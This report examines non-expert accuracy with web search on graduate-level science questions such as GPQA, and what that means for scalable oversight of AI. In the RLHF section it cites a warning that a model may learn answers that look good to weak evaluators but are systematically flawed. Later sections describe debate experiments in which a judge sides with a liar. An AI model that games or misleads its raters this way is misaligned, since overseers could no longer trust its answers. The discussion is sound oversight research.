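# Non-expert accuracy with web search on graduate-level science questions

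## Why researchers test non-experts on expert questions

Researchers have written sets of science questions that specialists can usually answer and that other educated people usually miss, even with ample time and unrestricted web access. These questions are nicknamed "Google-proof". The best-known set is GPQA, a collection of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that Rein and colleagues released in 2023. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives GPQA's headline results as 65% for experts and 34% for skilled non-experts, compared with 25% for random guessing. Developers mostly use GPQA to test AI models, but safety researchers also use it to study people who must judge expert material they do not understand.

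Training AI models can put people in exactly that position. For example, a rater at a company that trains a language model might have to choose between two of the model's answers to a question from a graduate student in chemistry. The rater has a browser, half an hour and no training in chemistry. The question is what happens to the three-dimensional arrangement around a carbon atom when one attached group replaces another. According to one answer, the arrangement flips; according to the other, a neighboring group in the same molecule joins in, so the arrangement flips twice and ends up as it began. The rater soon finds pages confirming that such substitutions normally cause a flip, and others confirming that neighboring groups sometimes interfere, but nothing on whether this molecule is an exception. A chemist would see from the drawing that it is, but the rater reasonably follows the general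 rule and picks the wrong answer.

That choice then goes into preference training, in which developers train a model on human judgments of which of its answers is better. The dominant form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes its simplest version in four steps. Raters rank a model's outputs. Developers combine the rankings where several people rated the same output. They use the result to build a reward model, a second model that can score any output. They then adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. None of these steps requires anyone to look up the right answer. If raters prefer the textbook rule in cases where the exception applies, the reward model learns to score the rule higher and the language model learns to state it. Saunders and colleagues (2022) warned in *Self-critiquing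 models for assisting human evaluators* that a model trained this way might learn to give answers that look good to the evaluator but are systematically flawed. Not every rating task carries this risk. According to Coyne, people who represent a community's sense of what is offensive need only belong to a representative pool, but people who supply evidence about whether a statement is true need some knowledge of the matter.

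The harm from wrong labels depends on how many there are and which pairs they affect. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, trained two reward models on a public collection of human preferences after swapping some of the labels at random. The margin by which the models separated preferred answers from rejected ones halved when about 16% of the labels were swapped for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger. The usual accuracy measure changed little, falling by 0.9 percentage points when Wu swapped 10%. A rater who guesses between two answers is wrong half the time, so guessing on a third of all pairs would mislabel about a sixth of them. These were small reward models trained on general conversations, so the exact percentages may not carry over to graduate chemistry. Random swaps are also probably less harmful than a non-chemist's mistakes, which will favor whatever sounds plausible,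 because a reward model can learn a consistent bias. In a further test, Wu swapped 30% of the labels and found far worse damage when the swaps were on close calls than on clear-cut pairs.

### Who counts as an expert, and how to read a score

In this report, an expert is a person who holds or is pursuing a doctorate in the field of the question, or who has equivalent experience. A skilled non-expert, such as a physicist answering a question on organic synthesis, is highly educated but works outside that field, and is often an expert in another. A novice has little or no training in the field or in the neighboring sciences. Grouping the last two together as "non-experts" is a mistake, because the physicist knows how to read a journal article and which kinds of source to distrust, and a novice may not, so a score from one group is a poor guide to the other. The expert gap is the experts' accuracy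 minus the non-experts' accuracy on the same questions. For GPQA, it is 31 percentage points.

Raw scores on multiple-choice questions flatter people who know nothing. The chance level is the score to expect from blind guessing, 25% with four options and 50% with two. A chance-corrected score removes it:

(score − chance) / (1 − chance)

For GPQA's skilled non-experts this gives (0.34 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.12, and for the experts (0.65 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.53. This would mean the non-experts knew the answer to roughly one question in eight and the experts to slightly more than half, but only if people either know an answer or guess blindly. Someone who can always rule out two of the four options and then guesses between the others will score 50%, which the formula converts to 33% known, even though that person never knew the answer. The score also depends on the number of options. Non-experts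 who know 12% of the answers and guess the rest will score 34% with four options but 56% with two, and many oversight experiments use two.

### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisors

Hiring a chemist would solve the rater's problem, unless the model knows more chemistry than any chemist the company could hire. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways people can supervise such models. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the ability to give models reliable supervision, whether as labels, reward signals or critiques, that keeps working after the models reach broadly human-level performance.

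*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) describes a problem with testing oversight methods. These methods are for questions with no other source of truth, since developers who had the true answers could train on them directly. But without the true answers, nobody can tell whether a method worked. The paper proposes starting with questions where the experimenter knows the answer but the judge, the person or weaker model who must decide whether an answer is right, does not. Irving and Askell were interested in debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Because the models of 2019 could not sustain a debate in ordinary language, they proposed using people in every role, with two specialists in a field, one of them lying, and a layperson to decide between them. They tried this informally on a question in theoretical computer science, and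 the layperson sided with the liar after misunderstanding the question.

In 2021, Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, generalized the idea into a method called sandwiching. The experimenter picks a task on which a model does better than one group of people and worse than another. The less capable group then has to get reliable work out of the model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, credit Cotra with the proposal and say that Irving and Askell anticipated it.

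Under the rules Bowman and colleagues set out, the non-experts may use the model however they like but may take no help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. They continue until they are convinced that the model is performing well, and only then can the experts check the result. In one example, which Bowman and colleagues borrow from Cotra, people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice, but they may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. The researchers can repeat the cycle with better methods. They want a method that works on the first attempt with nobody checking, because no one will be able to check the results once models outperform every expert.

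Bowman and colleagues left the experts out of their own experiment. In a multiple-choice test, the answer key (the list of answers recorded as correct) can take the experts' place, which makes question sets like GPQA convenient for oversight research. Google-proof questions are also useful because the ban on consulting expert writing matters less when people can search the web freely and still mostly fail.

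### Hidden texts and missing knowledge

An experimenter can put a judge at a disadvantage by hiding something that the debaters or the model can see. Irving and Askell built a toy version in which two debaters looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog, while the judge saw only the rectangles they drew on it and, at the end, one pixel that each debater revealed. In text versions, the debaters read an article and the judge sees only short quotations from it. Bowman and colleagues got a similar effect by giving participants five minutes to answer questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

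Hiding a text from the judge is easy to arrange, since any fluent reader can play the judge and becomes the expert once the experimenter hands the text back. But Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, object that the limit is artificial, because the long-run difference between people and more capable AI systems is likely to lie in reasoning and knowledge as well as in access to information. A judge who has missed a page of a story will also understand it once a debater quotes it, whereas a judge who has never studied organic chemistry can read the decisive sentence and not recognize it as decisive.

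Expert question sets test judges who lack the knowledge to answer them. Kenton and colleagues used GPQA in two versions, one with an explanatory article that only the debaters could read and one with only the question and two possible answers. This let them compare the disadvantage of not seeing a text with that of lacking knowledge, on similar material. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people without expertise in the ten scientific and technological developments under debate, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They gave the AI debaters no text that the participants could not read.

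Researchers who test people without expert knowledge need to check that they really lack it. Bowman and colleagues had five participants answer questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions ranging from high-school to professional level. One participant scored 84% unaided, compared with 57% for the rest, and also beat the model. The researchers excluded that person's data because they were studying whether people can supervise a model that knows more than they do, and this participant already knew more than the model.

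### What a question set has to get right

For a set to serve as a test of oversight, non-experts must fail, experts must succeed, and the answer key must be trustworthy.

If non-experts fail on their own, an oversight method has room to help. Irving and Askell therefore ask for plausible wrong answers and for judges who do not know the right answer in advance. The non-experts must also make a fair attempt. If someone gives up after two minutes without a browser, the experimenter learns little about what a diligent rater could do in half an hour.

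When experts answer the questions correctly, their success rules out reasons other than a lack of expertise for non-experts' failure. If experts also do badly, the questions may be ambiguous or have no settled answer, and non-experts' low scores no longer point to a lack of expertise. Bowman and colleagues also treat the experts' evaluation as the upper bound on the quality of supervision anyone could give the model, so if the experts do badly, the experiment has no upper bound for comparison.

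When the answer key is wrong, an expert who works the problem out correctly loses the mark, while a blind guesser still has one chance in four. If 10 of 100 recorded answers were wrong, a flawless expert would score 90% and a guesser would still average 25%, so a poor key makes the gap between experts and non-experts look smaller than it is. In an oversight experiment, a wrong key also penalizes the judge who correctly rejects a wrong answer, which is a worse problem. Irving and Askell accept that agreement among specialists gives only approximate truth, and consider it good enough for informative experiments. They also point out that the requirements conflict, because a question has to be hard enough to defeat the judge but easy enough for somebody to be sure of the answer. Fewer people are able to check the key when the questions are harder.

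### Answering a question and judging an answer

GPQA's 34% comes from people who answered the questions themselves. The rater in the chemistry example instead sees two finished answers and has to decide which to believe. Someone who is bad at answering questions could still be good at judging answers. Much of the hope for scalable oversight rests on that possibility, and *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, lists the claim that evaluation is easier than generation among the assumptions that scalable oversight depends on. Saunders and colleagues note, for example, that confirming a bug someone has pointed out in a program is easier than finding it, and Irving and Askell expect a sufficiently strong judge to follow arguments that the judge could not have thought of.

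Some evidence for the claim comes from AI models working on hard mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models write solutions and then check their own steps. The models consistently checked a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. This comparison favors checking, because a checker that approved every step would be right about all the correct ones and so match the writing score without any skill. The models did score above that baseline, but their results are little evidence of how well a person outside the field would do.

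People judging an AI system's answers may have to resist confident, well-written arguments, which people working alone don't face. Recchia and colleagues found that people became more confident in an AI system's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong. Participants can also score well without judging the model's answers at all. Suppose a participant knows the answers to 20% of the questions and accepts the model's answers on the rest, 75% of which are right. The participant will score 80%, better than either would alone, without having caught any errors by examining the model's arguments. Recchia and colleagues suspect that a strategy like this explains some of the gains in earlier experiments.

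Experimenters therefore need to know what the judge would have said without help. Kenton and colleagues include a condition in which the judge answers the question alone, and compare it with judging after a debate. Carro and colleagues test the same judge before and after the debate. Each judge picks one of two statements and gives a confidence from 0 to 100, reads the debate, and then picks again.

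## GPQA: how the questions were checked and what the scores mean

Six people worked on each GPQA question. An expert wrote it, with one right answer and three wrong ones. A second expert in the same field tried to answer it and gave comments, and the writer then revised it. A third expert answered the revised version, and three skilled non-experts tried to answer it with web access. NYU's *Can Good Benchmarks Contain Mistakes?* describes the checks, their cost and their weak points. It is a GPQA co-author's reply to critics who had found an error in one of the questions.

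The disputed question was about Kraus operators, the matrices physicists use to describe how noise alters a quantum state. The first expert to check it admitted to a careless mistake and accepted the writer's answer, adding that a solver could skip the calculation by testing which options met certain conditions. The second expert objected to the wording because Kraus operators belong to the process that changes a state, not to the state itself. The wording stayed because the procedure allowed only one revision, after the first check.

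GPQA cost about $120,000 to make, not counting the author's own salary, and the experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. The rough budget in the NYU post is two hours per question: 30 minutes for writing, 15 minutes for each of the two expert checks, and 20 minutes for each of the three non-experts. The non-experts averaged over 35 minutes per question, partly out of interest and partly because they earned large bonuses for correct answers. Low effort is therefore unlikely to explain their poor scores, although the average could hide some questions they abandoned early.

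The 15 minutes for an expert check is only an average used to estimate costs. *Think Fast* (2026), which compares AI models against human solving times, gives a range of 5 to 190 minutes for the questions in GPQA's most strictly filtered subset, based on experts' self-reported times.

The non-experts may have been allowed to use AI chatbots. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes their web access as unrestricted, and neither that paper nor the NYU post mentions a ban. A chatbot would not have helped much, though. When GPQA came out, OpenAI's best model, GPT-4, scored 39% on the filtered subset, so a non-expert who copied all its answers would have missed most of the questions.

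### Which questions the scores describe

The experts scored 65% on all the questions the project collected, before it removed the weak ones. There were probably more of these than the 448 questions that later papers count as GPQA, since $120,000 would pay for about 600 questions at $200 each.

The non-experts' 34% almost certainly describes the same collection as the experts' 65%, because a summary by GPQA's authors, quoted in the newsletter From the New World, compares the two directly. Both figures are often reported for the wrong questions. For example, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, a widely used list of AI benchmarks, gives them as scores on the filtered subset of 198 questions, but the filtering itself changes both groups' measured accuracy.

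The 74% is an adjustment to the experts' 65%. Experts disagreed with the question writer 35% of the time. GPQA's review of all the experts' responses found that in a quarter of these disagreements, the expert explicitly acknowledged or described a mistake of their own, as the first checker of the Kraus question did. Counting those cases as agreement gives 65 + (0.25 × 35), or about 74%.

*Sanity Checks* describes the figure differently, as the experts' score after discounting questions that they later judged flawed. The NYU post deserves more weight because it is the first-hand account. According to the post, the adjustment corrects for experts' mistakes on sound questions, and 74% is an estimate of the share of questions with an answer that experts can agree on. The other 26% is an upper limit on the share of faulty questions, because some experts will have made mistakes that they didn't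 notice or admit. But 74% could also be too high, since an expert who has just seen the official answer may be too quick to concede a mistake.

Counting the mistakes the experts acknowledged as right answers also raises their chance-corrected score from 53% to 65%, compared with 12% for the non-experts. All three figures depend on the know-or-guess assumption, which researchers often make. For example, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) models multiple-choice tests with a guessing rate of 1/n for a question with n options.

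The assumption is doubtful for GPQA because, according to *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026), its wrong options were meant to look plausible to non-experts. The paper reports a similar pattern in AI models. On the six GPQA questions that its method singled out, weaker models tended to answer almost at random, while stronger ones settled on the same plausible wrong option. Some knowledge of a subject can therefore lead to lower accuracy than guessing.

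This could change the 12% estimate a lot. If non-experts know 20% of the answers, and tempting wrong options cut their chance of guessing the rest correctly to 17.5%, they will score 0.20 + (0.80 × 0.175) = 34%. If they know none of the answers but can always rule out one wrong option, guessing among the other three will give them 33%. GPQA's result fits both cases about equally well, so the non-experts may have known a fifth of the answers or hardly any.

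The non-experts scored nine percentage points above blind guessing. They gave three answers to each of at least 448 questions, or at least 1,344 answers in total. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be about 1.3 percentage points. They are not fully independent, because the same people answered many questions, but even if the standard error were twice as large, luck would be very unlikely to explain the lead.

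### How filtering produced the Diamond subset

Developers mostly test their models on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts got right and most non-experts got wrong. According to Vals AI, a company that tests language models, at most one of the three non-experts could have answered correctly. *Sanity Checks* says both experts had to answer correctly, but the NYU post says the subset also includes questions that one expert got right and the other missed through a clear, demonstrable mistake.

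This filtering lowers the non-experts' score even if the remaining questions are no harder, because the same answers are used to choose the questions and to calculate the score. To see how much, suppose every non-expert has a 34% chance of answering each question correctly. The three answers to a question would then be distributed as follows.

| Non-experts correct, out of three | Share of questions | Result |
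|---|---|---|
| None | 28.7% | Kept |
| One | 44.4% | Kept |
| Two | 22.9% | Removed |
| Three | 3.9% | Removed |

The filter keeps 73.2% of the questions. On each kept question, at most one of the three non-expert answers was correct. Exactly one was correct on 44.4% of all questions, so the non-experts' recorded score on the kept questions is (44.4 × 1/3) / 73.2, or about 20%. A new group of non-experts would still score 34% on the same questions.

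Real questions vary in difficulty, so the filter does select harder ones, though by less than the recorded score suggests. Suppose non-experts have a 50% chance of answering each question correctly in one half of the set and an 18% chance in the other half, which again averages 34%. After filtering, the recorded score is 17%, but a new group would score 29% on the same questions. Only about five points of the 17-point drop come from the questions being harder.

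The original non-experts could not have averaged above 33% on Diamond, because it includes only questions that at most one of three non-experts answered correctly. This filter alone would explain a recorded score in the low twenties.

The filter also raises the experts' score. If every expert had a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, both would be right on 42% of the questions, and keeping only those would raise the recorded score to 100%. The looser rule in the NYU post would raise it less. Only one expert would be right on 45.5% of the questions, and if a quarter of those wrong answers were clear mistakes, the rule would let in another 11% of all the questions, making the recorded score about 89%. LabIndex, an aggregator of benchmark results, lists expert accuracy on Diamond as 81.3%. That figure is second-hand, but if it describes the experts who checked the questions, Diamond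 must have used the looser rule, because the stricter one would always give 100%.

In this simplified case, the gap between experts and non-experts grows from 31 points to about 69, even though the people and questions are the same. Measuring the real gap on Diamond requires testing new experts and new non-experts.

### OpenAI's expert baseline

*Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, reports that the company recruited new experts with PhDs to answer Diamond questions and that o1 beat them, scoring 77.3% on a single attempt. The text gives no score for the experts, but a news report excerpted in Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* puts it at just under 70%, and OpenAI later gave GPQA's expert baseline as 70% when it introduced a newer science test. People often cite a more exact figure, 69.7%, as a result of the original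 GPQA study, but the chemist Noel O'Boyle writes in *Improvement in reasoning performance of LLMs over time* (2026) that he could not find it there.

The announcement leaves out most of what a reader needs to interpret the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities, calls on developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use. OpenAI gives only the qualification, a PhD, though it broke no rule because the standard came out a year later. It does not say whether the experts could search the web or, more importantly, whether a chemist answered only the chemistry questions or all 198. Without that last detail, readers can't tell whether the score measures experts' accuracy in their own field or across all the questions, which are very different things.

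If the experts answered only questions in their own fields, about 70% is plausible. It is close to the 65% on the unfiltered collection, as we would expect if Diamond's filter mostly picked questions that the original experts happened to get right. If each expert answered every question, the 69.7% mixes expert and non-expert performance, and people working in their own fields would presumably have done better.

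O'Boyle assumes the second reading. He objects to calling a model superhuman for beating 69.7%, because nobody expects a biologist to do well on physics questions, and he expects that three experts sitting together would get everything right. He then estimates how scientists do outside their own fields. If a third of the questions fall within an expert's field and the expert gets all of those right, the score on the rest must be

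(69.7 − 100/3) × 3/2 ≈ 55%

O'Boyle offers this as a rough measure, but it does not hold up well. The main problem is that it assumes perfect scores inside the field, when GPQA's experts scored 65%, or 74% with the adjustment. Replacing 100% with 74% in the formula raises the estimate for questions outside the field to 68%. Using 65% raises it to 72%, which would mean that scientists do better outside their fields than inside them.

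The assumption that a third of the questions fall in each expert's field is also doubtful. OpenAI reports o1's majority-vote scores as 68.4% in biology, 65.6% in chemistry and 94.2% in physics, which match 13 of 19, 61 of 93 and 81 of 86 questions. Those totals add up to Diamond's 198 questions, so biology makes up only about a tenth of the set and chemistry nearly half. If OpenAI had recruited only chemists, and they had answered every chemistry question correctly, the same reasoning would put their accuracy outside their field at 43%. For biologists with a perfect score in biology, it would be 66%. A third is the right average only if OpenAI recruited equally from the three sciences and gave everyone the whole set.

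If the experts answered only questions in their own fields, the baseline doesn't show how well people do outside them. GPQA's 34% remains the better guide to non-expert accuracy, because it comes from people known to have been outside their fields. However, O'Boyle takes this group to be PhD-level people who are not scientists, while From the New World calls them PhD candidates in other domains.

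### Why searching did not close the gap

GPQA reports how often non-experts with web access answered incorrectly, but the scores do not show where their searches went wrong. There is also no reported score for the same people without the web, so even the nine points above chance could come from what they already knew. Every explanation of why search failed is conjecture, though some fit the known questions better than others.

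People outside a field may not know which term to search for, because a question can describe a phenomenon without naming it. This cannot be the whole explanation, because some questions include the term. Anyone given the disputed physics question could have searched for "Kraus operators", and the expert who objected to its wording cited a freely available encyclopedia article on the subject.

The theory needed for the physics question was free to read in that article, but a non-expert would still have had to understand it well enough to test four sets of matrices against it. This also counts against a second explanation, that the answers are in paywalled textbooks and journals. Restricted access must still have stopped some searches, particularly for recent or obscure results.

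A search can also fail because no page contains the answer. *Infant Agent* (2024), a paper on an AI system that uses software tools, describes Diamond questions as requiring deep reasoning, information from the web and scientific computation, but offers no measurements to support this. One chemistry question fits this description because its answer, 16, depends on counting isomers, molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. In a comment reproduced with the From the New World essay, a reader with a doctorate in organic chemistry doubted that most organic chemists would reach 16 without writing out all the possibilities. Looking up what an isomer is would not give a non-expert the count.

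In other cases the web may contain the right answer along with several wrong ones, and the searcher cannot tell which applies, as happened to the rater in the earlier chemistry example. GPQA's wrong options probably make this worse. If an option is wrong only because of a condition that non-experts overlook, a search will turn up reputable pages that seem to support it.

Some non-experts may have run out of time. They averaged a little over 35 minutes per question, but experts reported needing up to 190 minutes for the slowest Diamond questions, and someone who has to learn the subject first will need longer.

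Researchers could separate these explanations by giving non-experts one kind of help at a time. A list of search terms should raise scores if vocabulary is the obstacle, and a university library login should raise them if the obstacle is access to sources. The most informative test would be to give people the passage that settles the question. If they still chose the wrong option, better search tools would not help them judge expert material much better. The physics and isomer questions suggest that this would happen fairly often, though two questions are not much evidence.

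### Narrow knowledge or reasoning

Some critics doubt that GPQA measures reasoning. From the New World argues that a test designed so that generalists cannot pass it measures "highly specific domain expertise", and that developers who present it as a reasoning benchmark are misrepresenting it. In her talk *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel gives the example of Anthropic offering a score of 87% as evidence of its model's "graduate level reasoning". She considers this inference much too broad, because GPQA consists of multiple-choice questions in only three sciences and a model can pick the right option without reasoning.

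Reuel's objection is sound as far as rankings go, but the argument in From the New World goes too far. Generalists' failure shows that the questions require specialized knowledge, but not that such knowledge is enough. Experts who have the knowledge still miss many of the questions, and some spend more than an hour on one, which would be odd if they only had to recall a fact. Researchers who use the set also disagree about how to classify it. *Think Fast* lists GPQA Diamond under knowledge, while METR groups GPQA with mathematics contests and programming as a reasoning task.

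A buyer who wants a model to plan experiments needs to know whether a high score reflects careful reasoning or a very large memory, and a GPQA score does not show which. GPQA has also lost most of its value for ranking models. Epoch AI's *RIP classic benchmarks* describes it as clearly saturated, meaning that the best models now score too close to the ceiling for it to separate them.

Oversight researchers need less from the question set because they can use questions with either kind of difficulty. A judge who lacks a fact or cannot follow a derivation is unable to check a model's answer unaided, and so can take part in a test of whether debate or some other method helps. As Reuel points out, the GPQA paper states that its goal is to support the study of scalable oversight.

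The kind of difficulty also matters when researchers interpret the results. If a question depends on one obscure fact, an honest debater can quote a source that states it, and the judge can check the quotation. With a long derivation, the judge may have to follow every step or take the debater's word for it. A method could do well on the factual questions and fail on the derivations, and researchers would not see the failure in its average score across GPQA.

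## Trials of novices who had only the web

GPQA's non-experts were highly educated. A company that recruits raters from the general public will get many people with less training, who could do much worse.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested biology novices, defined as people who reported little or no experience of complex biological experiments. The researchers mainly wanted to know how much AI models help novices. Their comparison group had web access but no AI, so its results show how far novices can get with a browser and plenty of time.

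### How the trial worked

Ten people answered the written questions over two months. Most had studied subjects such as English, film, sociology or psychology. The researchers call them the non-STEM group, but the label is only approximate. One was studying for a degree in computer science, and another for a master's in psychology with a concentration in neuroscience. In one set of web-only notes, the writer mentions past laboratory work.

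Each of the ten participants alternated between the two conditions from task to task. This limits the effect of differences in ability, since a strong participant contributes to both scores. The other 47 participants had STEM backgrounds and could program in Python. They worked on longer coding tasks, typically one each, and the researchers randomly assigned each person to one condition.

Web-only participants could search the web and use other sources, but they could not use AI models or the AI summaries in search results. Participants in the other condition had several leading models of 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and could compare the models' answers.

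Participants had plenty of time, with an hour and a half for each question in four of the written sets and up to 13 hours for the longest task. They could stop early if they had made no real progress since their last checkpoint. The non-STEM group earned $28 an hour and the STEM group $50. Most participants in the written tasks had no bonus for correct answers, whereas GPQA's non-experts had large ones. Participants paid only by the hour had little reason to cheat or to persist with a difficult question.

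For four of the eight task sets, the researchers could also compare novices with biology experts. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues.

### Scores with and without AI

The table gives the average scores that Zhang and colleagues state in their text. A dash marks a score missing from the text. Several of these scores appear only in a chart, as do all the scores for the eighth set, World Class Biology.

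| Task set | Time limit | Web only | With AI models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | 1.5 hours | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) | 1.5 hours | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 1.5 hours | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |
| LAB-Bench | 1.5 hours | – | 42.2% | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 4 hours | – | 27.8% | – |
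| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark, one of three coding tasks | 5 hours | 16.7% | 77.8% | – |
| Long-Form Virology | 13 hours | 58.2% | 53.4% | – |

The web-only scores on VCT and HPCT are much lower than the 34% that non-experts scored on GPQA, but most of that difference could come from the format. A GPQA question has four options, one of them right. A VCT or HPCT question has between 4 and 10 statements, and people must select every correct one and no others. Someone who tosses a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right 6.3% of the time, a five-statement question 3.1% of the time, and a ten-statement question 0.1% of the time.

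The know-or-guess assumption gives a rough estimate of how much the format matters. Under it, GPQA's non-experts, who scored 34%, knew 12% of the answers. If they knew the same share on a test with five statements per question and tossed coins on the rest, they would score 0.12 + (0.88 × 0.031), or about 15%.

All-or-nothing scoring also hides partial knowledge. Suppose again that every question has five statements, and that a person has the same chance, p, of judging each one correctly. Their expected score is then p⁵. On VCT, the web-only novices would have judged about 55% of individual statements correctly, and the experts about 74%. On HPCT, the figures would be 64% and 79%. The novices therefore probably did little better than guessing on VCT, while the experts judged most statements correctly even though they missed more than three-quarters of the questions. These estimates depend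 on the number of statements. With ten per question, the same VCT scores would imply 74% for the novices and 86% for the experts.

LAB-Bench would allow a closer comparison with GPQA because its participants choose a single option, but it is one of the sets with no stated web-only score.

The VCT score is also based on few answers. Two participants worked on each of its 60 questions. If one of each pair had only the web, 5.1% corresponds to about three correct answers out of 60, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. The coding scores are based on even fewer. Fifteen people attempted the task, and scores of 16.7% and 77.8% would fit one success among six web-only participants and seven among nine with AI.

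The expert scores have better support, at least for VCT. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the testing of a newer AI model, reports an expert score of 21.1% on the questions without images, close to the 22.2% that Zhang and colleagues use. For HPCT, it cites SecureBio, a biosecurity organization and partner in the novice trial, as saying that 31% is above the median expert's score. The 31.0% in the table may therefore be an average raised by a few high scorers. Experts missed most of the questions on both tests, so the tests only partly meet the requirement that experts succeed where novices fail.

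### How large the benefit of AI was

Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The interval is for an odds ratio, not a ratio of accuracies. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, the odds rise from 1 to 4, but accuracy is only 1.6 times higher.

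When accuracy is low, the odds ratio is closer to the ratio of accuracies. After statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated that accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17% with AI. Odds at 5% accuracy are 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying them by 4.16 gives 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. Novices with AI were therefore about three and a half times as accurate as those without it. Applying the ends of the interval to the same 5% gives accuracies of 12% and 27%, so the benefit is clear but its size is uncertain.

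Novices often did worse than the models they were using. On the Molecular Biology Capabilities Test, the best model alone scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, the best model alone scored 60.5% and novices with AI scored 42.2%. On Humanity's Last Exam, however, novices with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Models have since improved, and the *Beam* report lists a score of 52% for its model on the VCT questions without images. A novice who copied that model's answers would far outscore both the 2025 novices and the experts.

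In the Long-Form Virology task, all participants received the research paper they needed. Those with only the web scored 58.2% and those with AI 53.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers suspect that supplying the paper removed much of the advantage of having AI, because participants only had to read the paper and not search for it. The result suggests that some people can use a technical source once they have the right one, which bears on why GPQA's non-experts failed despite having the web.

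This evidence is weak, though, because the participants had STEM backgrounds, their instructions left out a required section, and nobody attempted the task without the paper. The web-only score may be high simply because graders gave credit for each part of an answer.

### More time and misplaced confidence

Scale Labs ran the trial with SecureBio and two universities. Every 30 minutes, participants submitted their best answer so far and a confidence rating from 1 to 100. The web-only group's scores stayed largely flat, while novices with AI improved over time on most of the task sets. Scale Labs reports that the AI group's advantage often grew.

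GPQA's non-experts spent a little over 35 minutes per question, and some may have run out of time. Zhang's novices had more than twice as long on VCT and HPCT, but the extra time seems to have helped them very little. This suggests that more time will not make up for a lack of training. The result may not apply fully to skilled non-experts, since a physicist reading about chemistry might use a second hour better than a film graduate would.

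Participants could also have learned something without their scores rising. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a participant who went from two correct statements out of five to four still got no credit. Participants who felt stuck could stop early, which ruled out a late breakthrough. Because the checkpoints were half an hour apart, the scores do not measure gains from the first few minutes of searching. The trial tested longer sessions on single questions, so it did not establish whether weeks of study or practice with feedback would help.

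The participants' notes suggest why extra time helped so little. For each task set, the researchers published a randomly chosen pair of notes, one from each condition. A web-only participant on HPCT tried to eliminate wrong options but found the sources far too complex to understand. Another, on VCT, lacked the background knowledge to guess where the problem lay and could only start sifting through articles. A third, on a coding task, watched an entire video course to understand one algorithm. These few accounts are consistent with the idea that people outside a field can find relevant material and still be unable to use it.

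Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. When participants reported being 100% confident, their average score was about 35% with only the web and about 45% with AI. If a company kept only the labels its web-only raters were completely sure of, and these results carried over, about two-thirds of those labels would be wrong. The confident web-only answers scored well above the 5% to 10% that web-only novices averaged on VCT and HPCT. But the 35% comes from all the task sets combined, so the difference may reflect people feeling surer on the easier ones.

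AI made participants' confidence somewhat more informative. When stated confidence exceeded 40%, people with AI scored higher than web-only participants who were equally confident. But people with AI also claimed near-total confidence much more often, which can lead to more confident errors despite better calibration. For example, someone who is sure of nine answers and gets four right makes five confident errors, while someone who is sure of three and gets one right makes two.

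### Laypeople searching for a diagnosis

*Assessment of Diagnosis and Triage in Validated Case Vignettes Among Nonphysicians* (Levine and Mehrotra, 2021) measured what 5,000 American adults knew before they searched, which GPQA and Zhang's trial did not. Each participant read a plain-language description of a medical problem, fewer than 50 words long, and imagined it happening to a close family member. They named the three diagnoses they thought most likely and chose how urgently to seek care, then searched the web however they liked and answered again. The survey took place in April 2019, before AI chatbots were in wide use.

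Searching took about 12 minutes and raised the share of people who listed the correct diagnosis from 49.8% to 54.0%. Working from experience alone, 21 primary care physicians diagnosed 95.7% of the cases correctly. The main analysis reduced urgency to two levels, and people's accuracy on it was 74.5% before the search and 74.1% after. Their average confidence did not change.

After searching, about 85% of participants kept their original diagnosis, 9.6% went from wrong to right, and 5.4% went from right to wrong, for a small net gain. Participants corrected about one in five of the wrong diagnoses and abandoned about one in nine of the right ones. Levine and Mehrotra suggest that people may have looked for pages that supported their existing beliefs. Since nobody answered twice without searching, some of the changes may also have come from thinking again.

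After adjustment for other characteristics, people with a postgraduate education were 7.3 points more accurate at diagnosis than people who had not finished high school, but the uncertainty range included no difference. People in poor health were 16.3 points more accurate than those in excellent health. The researchers attribute this to experience of illness, which suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than general education.

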